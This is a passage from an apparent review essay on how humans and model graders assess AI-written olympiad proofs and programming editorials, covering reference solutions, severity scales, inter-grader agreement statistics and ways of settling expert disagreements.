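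Small inputs can also expose a false step. In another of their examples, four positive numbers satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The model combined this with the standard inequality x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^¼ and concluded that 8(xyzt)^¼ ≥ xyzt. This doesn't follow, because both inequalities give lower bounds on 2(x + y + z + t) and don't establish which bound is larger. The numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1 satisfy the first condition, since 28 ≥ 20, but the conclusion would require 16.9 ≥ 20. A human expert gave the proof 0 out of 7, but the researchers' model grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted the step.

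### Correct methods that differ from the reference

The expert marked four correct editorials as "different from golden". Two were for Easygoing Workplace, where the reference searches for a starting point x and arranges the workers in the order x, …, N, x − 1, …, 1. DeepSeek-R1 instead went through the hierarchy twice, first to find what was possible in each branch and then to assign the work. GPT-5 wrote the other two editorials. For Fickett's Conjecture, it counted border cells differently from the reference. For Jaunt Through the Garden, it gave a method that takes about N steps, while the reference explains one that takes about N² and leaves the faster one as an exercise.

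The reference can't serve as an upper limit, because in the last case GPT-5's editorial described a better algorithm. A grader who checked the editorial for the reference's steps would have marked it down.

The line between "same" and "different" is blurry. Hadhoud and colleagues told their expert that "same" means the editorial matches the official solution exactly, but told Gemini 3 Pro that it means the same core idea. The expert seems to have used the looser meaning too. For the problem Hungry Piplups, the reference merges sets of occupied positions in a tree, while GPT-5 counts how often each starting value occurs and then scans the positions once. Both rely on the limit of 500, and the expert called them the same.

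Unusual methods are especially risky for model graders. Luong and colleagues describe a geometry proof that took a completely different route from the reference. A human expert gave it 6 out of 7, and their model grader gave it 0. The proof's main lemma was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain segment has a fixed direction. The lemma is easy to prove with that condition, and the human repaired it but the model didn't. Luong and colleagues say the grader was too harsh on an unexpected approach, which is only part of the explanation. A grader with a reference that took the same route might have recognised what was missing.

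In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) try to supply that reference. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and had a model group them by method. The model then finds the group closest to the proof under review, divides a solution from that group into steps, and writes a rubric from those steps before it grades. The resulting grades agreed with human scores better than grades given without a reference, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro had been off by an average of 2.3 points out of 7 on one set of proofs. Choosing a similar reference may explain only part of the improvement, since the model also grades with a rubric. Choosing one also can't help when a proof uses a method that nobody on the forum used.

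Their grader also treats any contradiction with the reference as proof of an error. That is sound if the solution and the reference use terms the same way, but the two ways of measuring a chain in Dependency Flood would look like a contradiction.

The instructions can at least set the right priorities. A prompt printed in *QED-Nano* (2026) ranks the validity of the reasoning first, the problem's constraints second, the marking scheme third and the reference last. The reference serves as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so matching it is enough to be correct but isn't necessary. The experts for *QEDBENCH* likewise had to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever method it used.

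If a method has no counterpart in the reference, the grader has to find its central claim, try to prove it, and search equally hard for a small input that disproves it. If neither attempt succeeds, "undecided" is a more accurate grade than "incorrect".

### Agreement on the type of solution and the cause of failure

Hadhoud and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 73.3% of the labels for the type of correct solution and on 71.4% of the labels for why an algorithm fails. They conclude that the model reliably identifies the main cause.

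A grader could match these figures by always choosing the more common label in each group. The expert judged 11 of the 15 correct editorials to be the same as the reference and attributed 5 of the 7 incorrect ones to a wrong algorithm, so this grader would score 11/15 = 0.733 and 5/7 = 0.714, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Its instructions were to leave the type blank for any editorial it considered incorrect, so the three it rejected out of the 15 the expert accepted must count as disagreements. Excluding those three, it matched the expert on the type for 11 of the 12 editorials that both accepted. Likewise, it matched on the cause for five of the six that both rejected.

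Even the better figures don't show that the model is good at diagnosis, though it may well be, because the sample is too small and uneven. Always choosing "same" would match the expert on between 8 and 11 of the 12, depending on which three editorials Gemini 3 Pro rejected. Always choosing "wrong algorithm" would match on 4 or 5 of the 6.

### Why technique labels are weak evidence

It is tempting to judge an editorial by whether its technique labels, such as "greedy", match those of the reference, because this takes seconds and needs no expert. The expert's labels for the 22 editorials give this result:

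| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels match the reference | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Labels differ | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Treating a match as "correct" would agree with the expert's verdict on 16 of the 22 editorials, compared with 18 for Gemini 3 Pro and 15 for accepting every editorial. So the labels carry some information, perhaps partly because easy problems have an obvious method that every solver finds.

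The relationship was weaker on the full set of 83 problems, where Gemini 3 Pro assigned the labels. For each of the 19 models, Hadhoud and colleagues correlated matching labels with whether the resulting program passed. These correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.42, while the correlations between Gemini 3 Pro's judgement of correctness and passing ranged from 0.39 to 0.79.

A label such as "greedy" names a family of methods but not the specific decision that makes one of them work. The official greedy method for Arts and Computing Students first splits the row between neighbouring computing students. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's plans are also greedy, but both are wrong. In Jaunt Through the Garden, DeepSeek-R1's editorial had the same label as the reference, "dynamic programming", but was wrong.

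The list of labels also causes errors. For the problem Brilliance of Wings, the expert described the reference as graph theory and the models' editorials as set manipulation, but the editorials all count as matches because both descriptions fall under "Other". GPT-5's editorial for Fickett's Conjecture counts as a mismatch because the expert entered "Geometry" as a note under "Other" instead of choosing that label.

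Graders of proofs can make a similar mistake. Ma and colleagues examined cases where their model grader had scored proofs too high, and found that it rewarded them for following the rubric's structure or using sophisticated techniques, even when their central claims were false.

### How much detail a plan needs

Editorials and references both leave out details. A contestant who reads "use a segment tree" knows a standard way to build one, so that omission is harmless. But "pair the students greedily" leaves out the order in which the program forms the pairs, which determines whether the answer is right.

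A reasonable standard is that a competent programmer should be able to write the program from the description without making any decision that affects whether it is correct or runs within the time limit. If the text allows several readings, the grader can test each one. The algorithm is correct if all the natural readings work and incorrect if none do. GPT-5's plan for Arts and Computing Students fails on both readings of the expert's summary, so it is incorrect despite the ambiguity.

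An editorial is difficult to grade when it could describe either a working algorithm or a faulty one, depending on how it is read. The editorial form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", so two careful graders could choose differently without disagreeing about the algorithm. Researchers should decide how to label such editorials before grading starts. If the editorial is supposed to be a complete set of instructions, "incorrect" is the better default, with a note that the fault is missing detail.

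Proofs need a stricter rule because nobody will fill the gaps by writing a program. Dekoninck and colleagues worked out theirs with their graders:

| Acceptable in a correct proof | Makes the proof incorrect |
|---|---|
| A small calculation error that is easy to fix | Leaving out heavy algebra, even with the method outlined |
| A missed edge case that is easy to settle | Calling a step trivial when the reason is not obvious |
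| Skipping a step that follows with little work | Extending a pattern without describing it precisely or proving its properties |
| | Citing a source that an online search doesn't quickly find |

The rule on algebra would be too strict for most editorials, since the program does the calculation. The rule on patterns applies well to editorials, because a plan that works for N = 1, 2 and 3 and then continues "in the same way" is not yet an algorithm.

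Even with such rules, the grader has to decide what is obvious and to whom. For this reason, *QEDBENCH* has two rubrics for each problem, one that follows the standards of an undergraduate course and requires textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, and one that allows steps a specialist would find trivial. The same proof can reasonably pass under one and lose marks under the other, so a disagreement between graders may only mean they had different readers in mind.

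A grader can also err by demanding too much. Ma and colleagues found that their model grader sometimes scored good proofs too low because it required a justification for every minor step. As a practical check, if the reference leaves a routine step to the reader, a grader should not penalise a model's editorial for omitting it.

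## Separating major errors from minor ones

After finding an error, the grader has to decide how serious it is. A contest verdict is little help, because a program fails whether the editorial it is based on is nearly correct or badly wrong. Researchers have used at least three rules for severity, and a solution with a flaw that is minor under one rule can receive a zero under another.

### Three rules

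Hadhoud and colleagues rate an incorrect editorial by the work needed to repair it. "Minor edits needed" means a small change would make it correct, such as correcting an off-by-one error or adding a missing boundary case. "Major edits needed" means the structure almost works but key components need significant reworking. "Completely wrong" means no part can be salvaged.

Luong and colleagues rate a proof by how much it achieves. Their IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), has four levels:

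| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | Complete and fully rigorous |
| Almost | 6 | Sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps |
| Partial | 1 | Substantial progress of a kind listed in the problem's grading guidelines |
| Incorrect | 0 | No key step, or a fundamental flaw |

A proof can't earn 6 points if it makes an unjustified claim or omits the proof of a major component. The scale skips from 1 to 6 because most olympiad solutions are either essentially correct, earning 5 to 7 points, or far from a solution, earning 0 to 2. Human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7, but the model grader had to choose 0, 1, 6 or 7.

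The *AutoFyn Technical Report* grades models' proofs of the 2026 IMO problems by the researchers' own completion rule, not the contest's standard. A proof earns 7 only if the argument is complete, and 0 if it leaves any "load-bearing" step (one on which the conclusion depends) unproved. A model that had not written the proof audited it, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Hasan and colleagues describe the standard in full in a companion study. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40 out of 42 in one set-up, which is not a multiple of 7, so some proofs evidently received marks between 0 and 7. Those marks presumably went to proofs with flaws in less important steps.

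### One flawed proof under all three rules

Suppose the problem is to find the most integers one can choose from 1 to 100 so that none divides another. Here is an invented solution. Every number from 1 to 100 is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2, counting 1 as a power of 2. The range contains 50 odd numbers, so among any 51 chosen numbers, two have the same odd part, and the smaller of these divides the larger. The answer is therefore 50.

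The answer is right, but the solution shows only that nobody can choose more than 50 numbers. It still needs to show that choosing 50 is possible, which would take one sentence saying that the numbers from 51 to 100 work because doubling any of them gives more than 100.

This solution needs minor edits under the repair rule but earns 0 under the completion rule, because the answer depends on an example that the solution never gives. The IMO-Bench score depends on the grader. One who sees a small gap would give 6, while a more literal grader would call it an unjustified claim and give 1, or 0 if the guidelines don't list the upper limit as progress.

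A second solution might have the opposite gap, giving the numbers from 51 to 100 but asserting without proof that no larger choice exists. The missing proof contains the main idea of the problem.

| Rule | Limit proved, example missing | Example given, limit unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Repair effort | Minor edits | Major edits |
| IMO-Bench | 6, 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Completion | 0 | 0 |

The repair rule and the completion rule differ most on gaps that are short but essential. The completion rule gives the same score to a solution missing one sentence as to one missing the main idea.

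This also affects comparisons between systems. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in the coding agent made by its provider, Z.ai, and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which has a model work on a problem over many rounds. Closing one short gap in each of two proofs could add 14 points. It is therefore unclear from the 11.3-point rise whether AutoFyn helped the model find new ideas or finish arguments it nearly had.

### The seven incorrect editorials

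The expert in Hadhoud and colleagues' study rated the severity of all seven editorials that they judged incorrect:

| Problem | Model | Cause | Severity | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and Computing Students | DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong algorithm | Completely wrong | Lets students move freely |
| Chained Maimai Slides | DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong algorithm | Completely wrong | Invents a condition |
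| Arts and Computing Students | GPT-5 | Wrong algorithm | Major edits | Pairs some students too early |
| Fickett's Conjecture for Polyominoes | DeepSeek-R1 | Suboptimal but correct | Major edits | Scans the whole grid each time |
| Hungry Piplups | DeepSeek-R1 | Suboptimal but correct | Major edits | Rereads the records for every query |
| Dependency Flood | GPT-5 | Wrong algorithm | Minor edits | Stores one chain length instead of two |
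| Jaunt Through the Garden | DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong algorithm | Minor edits | Changes its recurrence partway through |

The two minor cases seem inconsistent with the form's definitions. "Wrong algorithm" means that the main idea cannot solve the full problem, but if a small adjustment makes the solution correct, the idea was nearly right. "Correct algorithm, incorrect approach" seems to fit better, but the expert never used it. Perhaps the expert chose the cause based on the method as written, and the severity based on how close it was to a method that works. The form doesn't rule this out, but another expert could easily interpret the form differently.

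The line between minor and major errors is also unclear. The Dependency Flood editorial needs a second number for each course, and the one for Fickett's Conjecture needs a list of border cells. The expert called the first error minor and the second major, although the second repair looks no larger.

Gemini 3 Pro gave the same severity rating as the expert for three of the seven editorials, with a kappa of 0.152. A grader who always answered "major edits needed" would also have matched three.

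The published kappa shows that Gemini 3 Pro came close to doing this. It had accepted one of the seven editorials as correct and so gave it no severity, leaving six ratings. If it chose "completely wrong" *a* times, "major" *b* times and "minor" *c* times, chance agreement is

pₑ = (2a + 3b + 2c) / 49

Only a numerator of 16 gives the reported kappa. Since *a* + *b* + *c* = 6, *b* must be 4, so Gemini 3 Pro labeled four of the six "major".

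Without the editorial that Gemini 3 Pro accepted, raw agreement would rise to three out of six, but kappa would still be between 0.10 and 0.25. These figures are all imprecise because there are so few cases. The usual approximation puts the 95% interval for the reported kappa at about −0.4 to 0.7, and Hadhoud and colleagues treat their severity results as exploratory.

The two graders also worked from different definitions. The expert's form describes a major error as one where the structure "almost works", while the model's prompt requires only that the core structure be "somewhat aligned". The model's middle category is therefore wider, which may partly explain why it used that category so often.

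### Why severity is harder to judge than correctness

A grader can show that an algorithm is incorrect with a single input, such as the row AACA for GPT-5's plan in Arts and Computing Students. Judging severity also requires a correct solution to compare it with, ideally the nearest one:

severity of E = the smallest cost of turning E into S, over all correct solutions S

A grader rarely knows every correct solution. Overlooking one can make the grader overestimate the repair an error needs, but never underestimate it, so a grader who relies on a single reference solution will tend to be too harsh. This happened with the geometry proof that Luong and colleagues describe, where only the human grader saw how to repair the main lemma.

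There are at least two ways to repair DeepSeek-R1's editorial for Jaunt Through the Garden. The expert noted that the editorial began with a recurrence in two variables, as the reference does, then suddenly switched to one variable. Keeping the original recurrence might take only a small edit. Finding the correct version of the faster formula that the editorial seemed to be attempting could be much harder. The expert's comment mentions the faster formula, but the label "minor" fits the simpler repair better.

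Graders who have the same repair in mind can still measure its size differently. The Dependency Flood repair adds only a few sentences, but those sentences contain the observation that makes the problem solvable. One grader may count the words to change and another the ideas to add. The form gives examples of small edits but no rule for choosing between these measures.

Unproved claims in a proof are also hard to classify as major or minor errors. The size of the gap depends on how hard the claim is to prove, so the grader has to prove it, or at least see how a proof would go. If the claim is false, the proof needs a different argument.

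Olympiad organisers avoid much of this work by deciding the value of common gaps in advance. vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, explains that organisers write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam to cover typical partial progress. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* says that grading incomplete proofs requires a standard way to decide how big a gap is and how much credit remains. Luong and colleagues say that olympiad graders usually give consistent scores and that few solutions fall completely outside the scheme, though they give no agreement figure. That experience comes from students' solutions, and a scheme helps less when a model takes an unexpected route.

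### Evidence from larger samples

Luong and colleagues ran a larger test on IMO-ProofBench, the 60-problem proof-writing part of IMO-Bench. They compared human grades with those of their model grader on 840 solutions from 14 models. The most common disagreement was over whether a solution was "incorrect" or "partial", even though the grader had a reference solution and guidelines listing what counted as progress. One possible reason is that the human experts could also reward progress that the guidelines left out.

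Confusing these two levels changes the score by only one point out of seven, so a grader can often choose the wrong level and still be close in points. On IMO-GradingBench, a companion set of 1,000 graded proofs, models had to choose the level without a reference or guidelines. OpenAI's o3 chose the right level most often, in 54.0% of cases, compared with about 25% for guessing. Google's Gemini Deep Think was right in only 50.2% of cases but had the lowest average error in points, at 18.4% of the scale compared with 20.2% for o3.

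Human graders also tend to agree more on a proof's approximate score than on its exact score. When two annotators scored the 48 proofs in which Ospanov and colleagues had planted errors, they gave the same score to 28 and were within one point of each other on 41. On a separate sample of 50 proofs with errors planted by a model, two experts gave the same score about half the time but never differed by more than one point.

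*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, reports a similar pattern for a model. Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 chatbot conversations written for the purpose. It matched the reference label on 87% of conversations for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question, but on only 38% to 58% for four qualities with ordered levels. On those four, it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time, but a one-level difference still matters if it separates "almost" from "partial".

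Rao and Callison-Burch's results on university chemistry answers suggest that partial credit is especially difficult to assign. Of 27 criteria, Gemini 3 Flash agreed least with the human graders on the one for partly explaining a relationship between two kinds of energy, with a kappa of −0.385. The criterion for fully explaining it had a kappa of 0.323. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the negative value to the model giving credit where the humans did not.

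The rubric's layout may be as much to blame. A full explanation was worth about two points and a partial one about one, so the human graders probably ticked "partial" only when the answer fell short of "full". The model judged each criterion in a separate request, and could reasonably decide that a full explanation also met the criterion for a partial one. Presenting severity levels as options in a single question is safer than making each level a separate yes-or-no criterion.

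Disagreement over severity would do less harm if graders were more consistent about serious matters than minor ones. Rao and Callison-Burch's study of AI research assistants indirectly tests whether they are. Human researchers wrote 931 yes-or-no criteria for the assistants' reports and weighted each from 1 to 3 by importance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then applied all of them to reports from three systems.

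| Weight | Meaning | Paired judgements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nice to have | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 | Supporting point | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 | Core finding | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The two graders agreed least on the least important criteria, but they agreed no better on core findings than on supporting points. For reports from Google's system, kappa fell as importance rose, from 0.417 to 0.389 to 0.314, even though raw agreement increased slightly. The importance weights describe how much a criterion matters, not how badly a response fails it. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that graders are more reliable on what matters most.

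### Possible remedies

One remedy is to have the grader write down the smallest repair before choosing a severity. Others can check a repair such as "Store the longest chain starting at each course as well, and add it to the test", for example by applying it and comparing the new method with the reference on small inputs. If a second grader knows a shorter repair, the two have something specific to discuss.

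A general explanation of the fault is probably not enough to separate major errors from minor ones. Hadhoud and colleagues' prompt required Gemini 3 Pro to explain why each incorrect algorithm failed, but its agreement on severity was still poor. An explanation can be correct without showing how far the editorial is from a correct solution.

Ospanov and colleagues tested a more demanding form of justification, MABGrader, in which a model writes a defence of every score from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly rates how fair the defended scores are, concentrating on the most promising and the least examined ones. Compared with an earlier grading method, weighted kappa with the human scores was 26.4% higher and grading error was 14% lower. MABGrader also did consistently better than taking the most common of 16 ordinary gradings, so extra computing alone probably doesn't explain the gain.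 This suggests that arguing for specific grades helps, but the model was defending scores rather than writing repairs, and the test used proofs, not editorials.

Using fewer levels is simpler and loses little precision. Converting the experts' scores from 0 to 7 into the four IMO-Bench scores changes them by an average of 3.9% of the scale, or about a quarter of a point. The changes are concentrated in the middle of the scale, where an expert's 3 becomes "partial" and a 4 becomes "almost".

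Using fewer levels also raises raw agreement because graders match by chance more often. Two graders choosing at random would agree half the time with two levels and an eighth of the time with eight. Dekoninck and colleagues found 90.4% agreement on correct-or-incorrect grades, while Ospanov and colleagues' annotators gave identical scores to 58% of proofs on a longer scale. This difference doesn't show that Dekoninck and colleagues' graders were much better.

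Merging levels helps most when graders often confuse them. Combining "partial" with "incorrect" would remove the most common confusion on IMO-ProofBench, but also the only credit for real progress on an unfinished proof. IMO-Bench instead keeps both levels and puts them close together in points. *QEDBENCH* sets its levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, so confusing the bottom two changes a score by 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the top two. If its graders confuse the lowest levels as often as those on IMO-ProofBench do, the wider spacing there will make their scores less consistent.

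A third remedy is to tie deductions or caps to named gaps, as the ProofBench schemes do, so that the grader has to recognise a gap instead of estimating its size. Ospanov and colleagues' 48 proofs are a favourable test, because every planted error matches a named deduction. Even so, the two annotators gave different scores to 20 proofs, and differed by more than one point on seven. No comparison group graded without a scheme, so it is unknown how much disagreement named gaps remove.

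Ospanov and colleagues deducted more points for errors in fundamental steps because these can also undermine later criteria. A grading scheme should therefore specify which later points a proof loses when an early step fails.

The most useful change in a new rubric would be to have graders record the size of the repair separately from whether the conclusion depends on the gap. For the invented proof about numbers from 1 to 100, the entries would be "one sentence" and "yes". Researchers could then apply either the repair rule or the completion rule without regrading the proof, and could measure grader agreement on each entry.

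## Organising expert graders and settling their disagreements

Two careful experts can give the same proof different grades under the same rubric. Organisers have some solutions graded twice to find out how often this happens, and they choose and prepare graders carefully to try to prevent needless differences. How they do this affects both the grades and what the published agreement figures mean.

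### Choosing graders

Dekoninck and colleagues contacted each of their 13 graders personally to check that they were qualified and motivated. They gave undergraduate problems only to graders with the necessary background, and graders could decline any proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise. University mathematics is broader, so *QEDBENCH* gave experts only problems from fields in which they had published.

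At research level, Schmitt and colleagues rely on each problem's author to grade the solutions. The author probably knows the problem better than anyone else, but may still meet unfamiliar arguments. One grader admitted they had not known the correct solution that the models found, although it was "relatively fundamental".

### Preparing them to grade

Schmitt and colleagues' website hides the models' names behind labels such as "Answer A", shuffles the labels for each grader, and reveals the names only after all the answers to a question have grades. A grader who learned one name earlier could guess the others by elimination. A grader may still recognise a model by its style.

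Before the main grading begins, graders usually calibrate by scoring the same solutions separately and comparing the results. In Dekoninck and colleagues' pilot, four experienced graders marked about 300 proofs, roughly 35% of them twice, and the organisers used the graders' questions to rewrite the instructions. In a smaller exercise described in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, two raters score the same ten responses from 0 to 3, discuss every gap of two points or more, and look for habits such as one rater always scoring low.

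Graders can also learn to predict each other's answers without judging any better. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark on content moderation, guards against this by telling its annotators that calibration is not meant to force agreement on ambiguous cases. It also leaves the practice items out of its agreement figures.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) limits calibration in another way. Its plan, fixed in advance, allowed one meeting to clarify the criteria, with no further rounds to reach a target level of agreement. Two annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 episodes of AI agents at work. On one question, they agreed on 78 episodes before the meeting and 89 after it. Kappa was still only 0.306, partly because both annotators answered "yes" most of the time. Both rounds apparently used the same episodes, so some of the gain may come from what the annotators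 said about particular cases.

It is hard to say how much calibration helps. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts with no shared calibration examples rated 75 add-on "skills" for medical research agents and gave the same rank to only 28. In *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) held weekly calibration sessions for instructors grading student research proposals, but Krippendorff's alpha still averaged only 0.20 over 36 criteria. Neither study had a comparison group.

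Help during grading can also affect how often graders agree. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing graders a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Graders reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the graders' before and after they introduced the lists, and found no significant difference. This check does not cover double grading, where two graders who read the same list will tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. They may therefore agree more often than their individual accuracy would suggest.

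### What double grading has found

Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the answers to 43 of their questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. Ma and colleagues gave 41% of their 435 proofs to more than one expert. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied proofs written by students rather than models. One graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant independently graded each of 30 submissions to a five-part problem. The table also includes the two samples from Ospanov and colleagues.

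| Source | Texts | Scale | Graded twice | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Competition proofs | Correct or incorrect | About 500 proofs | 90.4% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Competition proofs | 0–7 | About 180 proofs | – | 87.5% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Proofs with errors planted by people | 0–7 | 48 proofs | 58% | 85% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Proofs with errors planted by a model | 0–7 | 50 proofs | 51% | 100% |
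| Schmitt and colleagues | Research-level solutions | 0–3 | 144 comparisons | 56.2% | 89.6% |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Students' proofs | Rubric levels | 150 parts | 86.7% | – |

The average for the students' proofs combines widely different rates of agreement. The assistants agreed on the quality of every answer to one part of the problem, but on only 70% of the answers to another. They agreed more often about the quality of the writing, at 95.3%.

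Schmitt and colleagues also compared the eight separate marks on their form:

| Mark | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 93.7% |
| Problem understanding | 81.5% |
| Usefulness | 75.9% |
| Invented theorems or papers | 74.4% |
| Misunderstanding of a concept | 74.0% |
| Mistake in a calculation | 70.4% |
| Creative insight | 68.9% |
| Flawed logic | 66.7% |

Graders probably agreed so often on the result because they could check it against the sample solution. They agreed least on whether the logic was flawed, which is the mark closest to measuring how sound the reasoning is. The two graders disagreed on this mark in a third of the comparisons.

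Some of these agreement rates may be little better than chance. If two graders each reported an invented source in 15% of solutions, chosen at random, they would agree on 74.5% of them, almost exactly the observed figure. The actual chance level depends on how often graders used each mark in this sample, but Schmitt and colleagues report only raw agreement.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had two experts judge whether two models' responses to 101 law and finance tasks met each criterion in the rubric. Kappa between the experts was 0.589, a modest result given that the rubrics' writers had tried to make every criterion objective and limited to a single point.

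### Which figures are comparable

In their summary, Schmitt and colleagues describe agreement on the progress score as high, at about 90%. That figure counts grades within one point of each other as agreement. The share of identical grades is 56.2%, which is the figure comparable to Dekoninck and colleagues' 90.4%.

Agreement within one point also depends on the length of the scale. Two graders choosing at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time on a scale from 0 to 3, but only 34.4% of the time on one from 0 to 7. Ma and colleagues' 87.5% on the longer scale is therefore more impressive than the 89.6% on the shorter one. The chance level for their graders was probably above 34.4%, though, because real graders don't use every score equally often and many of the proofs earned low scores.

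Raw agreement must be converted to kappa before the two can be compared. In Dekoninck and colleagues' whole collection, 43% of the proofs were correct. If the double-graded proofs had the same mix, chance agreement would be about 51%, and the raw agreement of 90.4% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.80. The experts grading proofs still agreed more than those in law and finance, whose kappa was 0.589, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 90.4% and 0.589.

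In Zyska and colleagues' results, two measures of agreement differed widely on the same grades. Weighted raw agreement, which counts close grades as partial agreement, averaged 0.79, while alpha was 0.20. On the criteria for a proposal's metadata, the two figures were 0.83 and 0.00. The researchers consider the raw figure more informative where nearly all the grades are the same, but it doesn't measure whether the graders would recognise the rare bad proposal.

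Agreement figures can also measure something other than grading. Akyürek and colleagues report 93.9% agreement between experts, but the second expert was reviewing whether each criterion belonged in the rubric, so the figure doesn't measure how consistently experts apply the criteria to a response.

Differences of a few points usually mean little. With only 48 proofs, the 95% interval around Ospanov and colleagues' 85% runs from roughly 75% to 95%. The choice of proofs matters too. About 100 of Dekoninck and colleagues' 500 double-graded proofs seem to come from the pilot, when the instructions were still changing and only experienced graders took part. The changing instructions would lower agreement, while the graders' experience would raise it.

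### Why experts disagree

Graders often disagree because one of them missed an error. This was the cause of most of the disagreements that Dekoninck and colleagues' coordinator reviewed, and clearer instructions could not have prevented those. Mahinpei and colleagues saw the same pattern among the teaching assistants.

Graders who miss an error usually don't know that they have. Dekoninck and colleagues let graders mark a judgement as uncertain, and graders did this for less than 3% of the proofs. Yet when two graders judged the same proof, they disagreed 9.6% of the time. Even if graders would have disagreed on every proof marked uncertain, the label would have identified less than a third of the disagreements. It is useful for borderline cases, but it can't replace a second reading.

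Other disagreements come from missing knowledge. Schmitt and colleagues found that some second graders had marked a solution as incorrect because they did not know that a result it cited existed and applied. A grader may also make the opposite mistake and accept an invented theorem that sounds plausible. Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer such mistakes from their regular graders, who know the subject of their own questions better. This is reasonable, so the 56.2% may understate the reliability of the published grades. Nobody has measured how often a question's author would agree with an equally well-informed colleague.

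Two graders may also agree about the mathematics but give different grades because the criterion is ambiguous. Under the marking criteria in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), for example, a solution can earn 5 out of 5 while "using trivial results without thorough justification", but "non-trivial properties used without proof" are a major error that puts a solution at 2 out of 5. If a proof uses a standard inequality without proving it, two graders could differ by three points because only one of them considers the inequality trivial.

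Graders may also bring their own standards to a rubric that seems clear. The *QEDBENCH* rubric allows steps a specialist would find trivial, but the expert graders often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid deriving the central step. University teachers would do the same with a student's homework, and the rubric does not seem to have changed this habit.

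Some disagreements between experts hardly matter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), medical experts answered questions about patients' records, and two experts directly agreed on 326 of 500 answers in the main group. Of the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39.2% involved equivalent or interchangeable answers, 36.4% were clinically insignificant, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. Another 7.0% came from ambiguous questions or evidence. Researchers who grade proofs could sort their disagreements the same way to find out whether they need better instructions or more careful readers.

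### Settling a disagreement

Settling a disagreement requires knowing why each grader chose their grade. The experts for *QEDBENCH* justified each score in writing and marked each error on a copy of the proof. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* requires written reasons only for the lowest and highest scores. For proofs, reasons are at least as important for the middle scores, where graders have to judge how serious a gap is.

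Once the graders have given their reasons, the organiser can choose a remedy that suits the cause of the disagreement. If one grader may have missed an error, the other can point to the line. If they disagree about whether a theorem exists, they can look it up or ask a specialist. If the criterion is ambiguous, the organiser has to decide what it means and apply that decision to solutions already graded too. Otherwise, two proofs with the same gap could get different grades because one was graded before the decision and the other after it.

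Averaging two experts' grades is a poor substitute for resolving their disagreement. If one expert gives a proof 7 and the other finds a fatal error and gives it 0, the average is 3.5, which is a grade for a half-finished proof, and neither expert thinks the proof is that.

Ma and colleagues' experts settled their disagreements through discussion, while *QEDBENCH* sent disagreements to a third expert. Discussion costs less and works well when one grader can show the other an error, but on matters of judgement the more confident or senior person may prevail. A third expert avoids this problem only by judging independently, which is hard after reading the first two opinions. One solution is for the third expert to grade the proof first, then read the earlier graders' reasons and make a final decision.

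Some cases have no right answer under the rubric as written. *RuleSafe-VL* lets annotators treat a case as underdetermined, and flags it for adjudication if a decision would require unsupported assumptions. In proof grading, such a label would show which criteria need rewriting.

The organiser should also check whether one grader is involved in more disagreements than the others. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, the coordinator spoke to any grader who had many disagreements to clarify the instructions.

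### What a consensus score hides

After adjudication, each solution has a single grade, so a dataset that contains only these grades does not show where the experts disagreed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, 62 of the 120 episodes still had at least one disputed answer after two rounds of labelling, and the annotators then settled every dispute in a meeting. The study publishes its agreement figures from before adjudication, as do Ospanov and colleagues, who report 20 initial differences for 48 final grades.

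*QEDBENCH* compares model graders with the experts' consensus, but the main paper doesn't report how often two experts agreed before a third was consulted. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a model differs from the consensus more than one expert typically differs from another. A model that gives 0.75 where the consensus is 0.9 may have made a mistake, or it may have matched one of the original graders.

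Removing unresolved cases hides even more disagreement. In the second group of patients in the myeloma study, experts directly agreed on 67% of the answers and settled another 22% through adjudication. The researchers excluded the remaining 11%. Excluding them makes the reference answers more trustworthy but also makes the test easier, because the excluded questions are probably among the hardest.

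A dataset should therefore include each grader's original score and reasons, along with the final grade and the cause of any change.

### The cost of a second opinion

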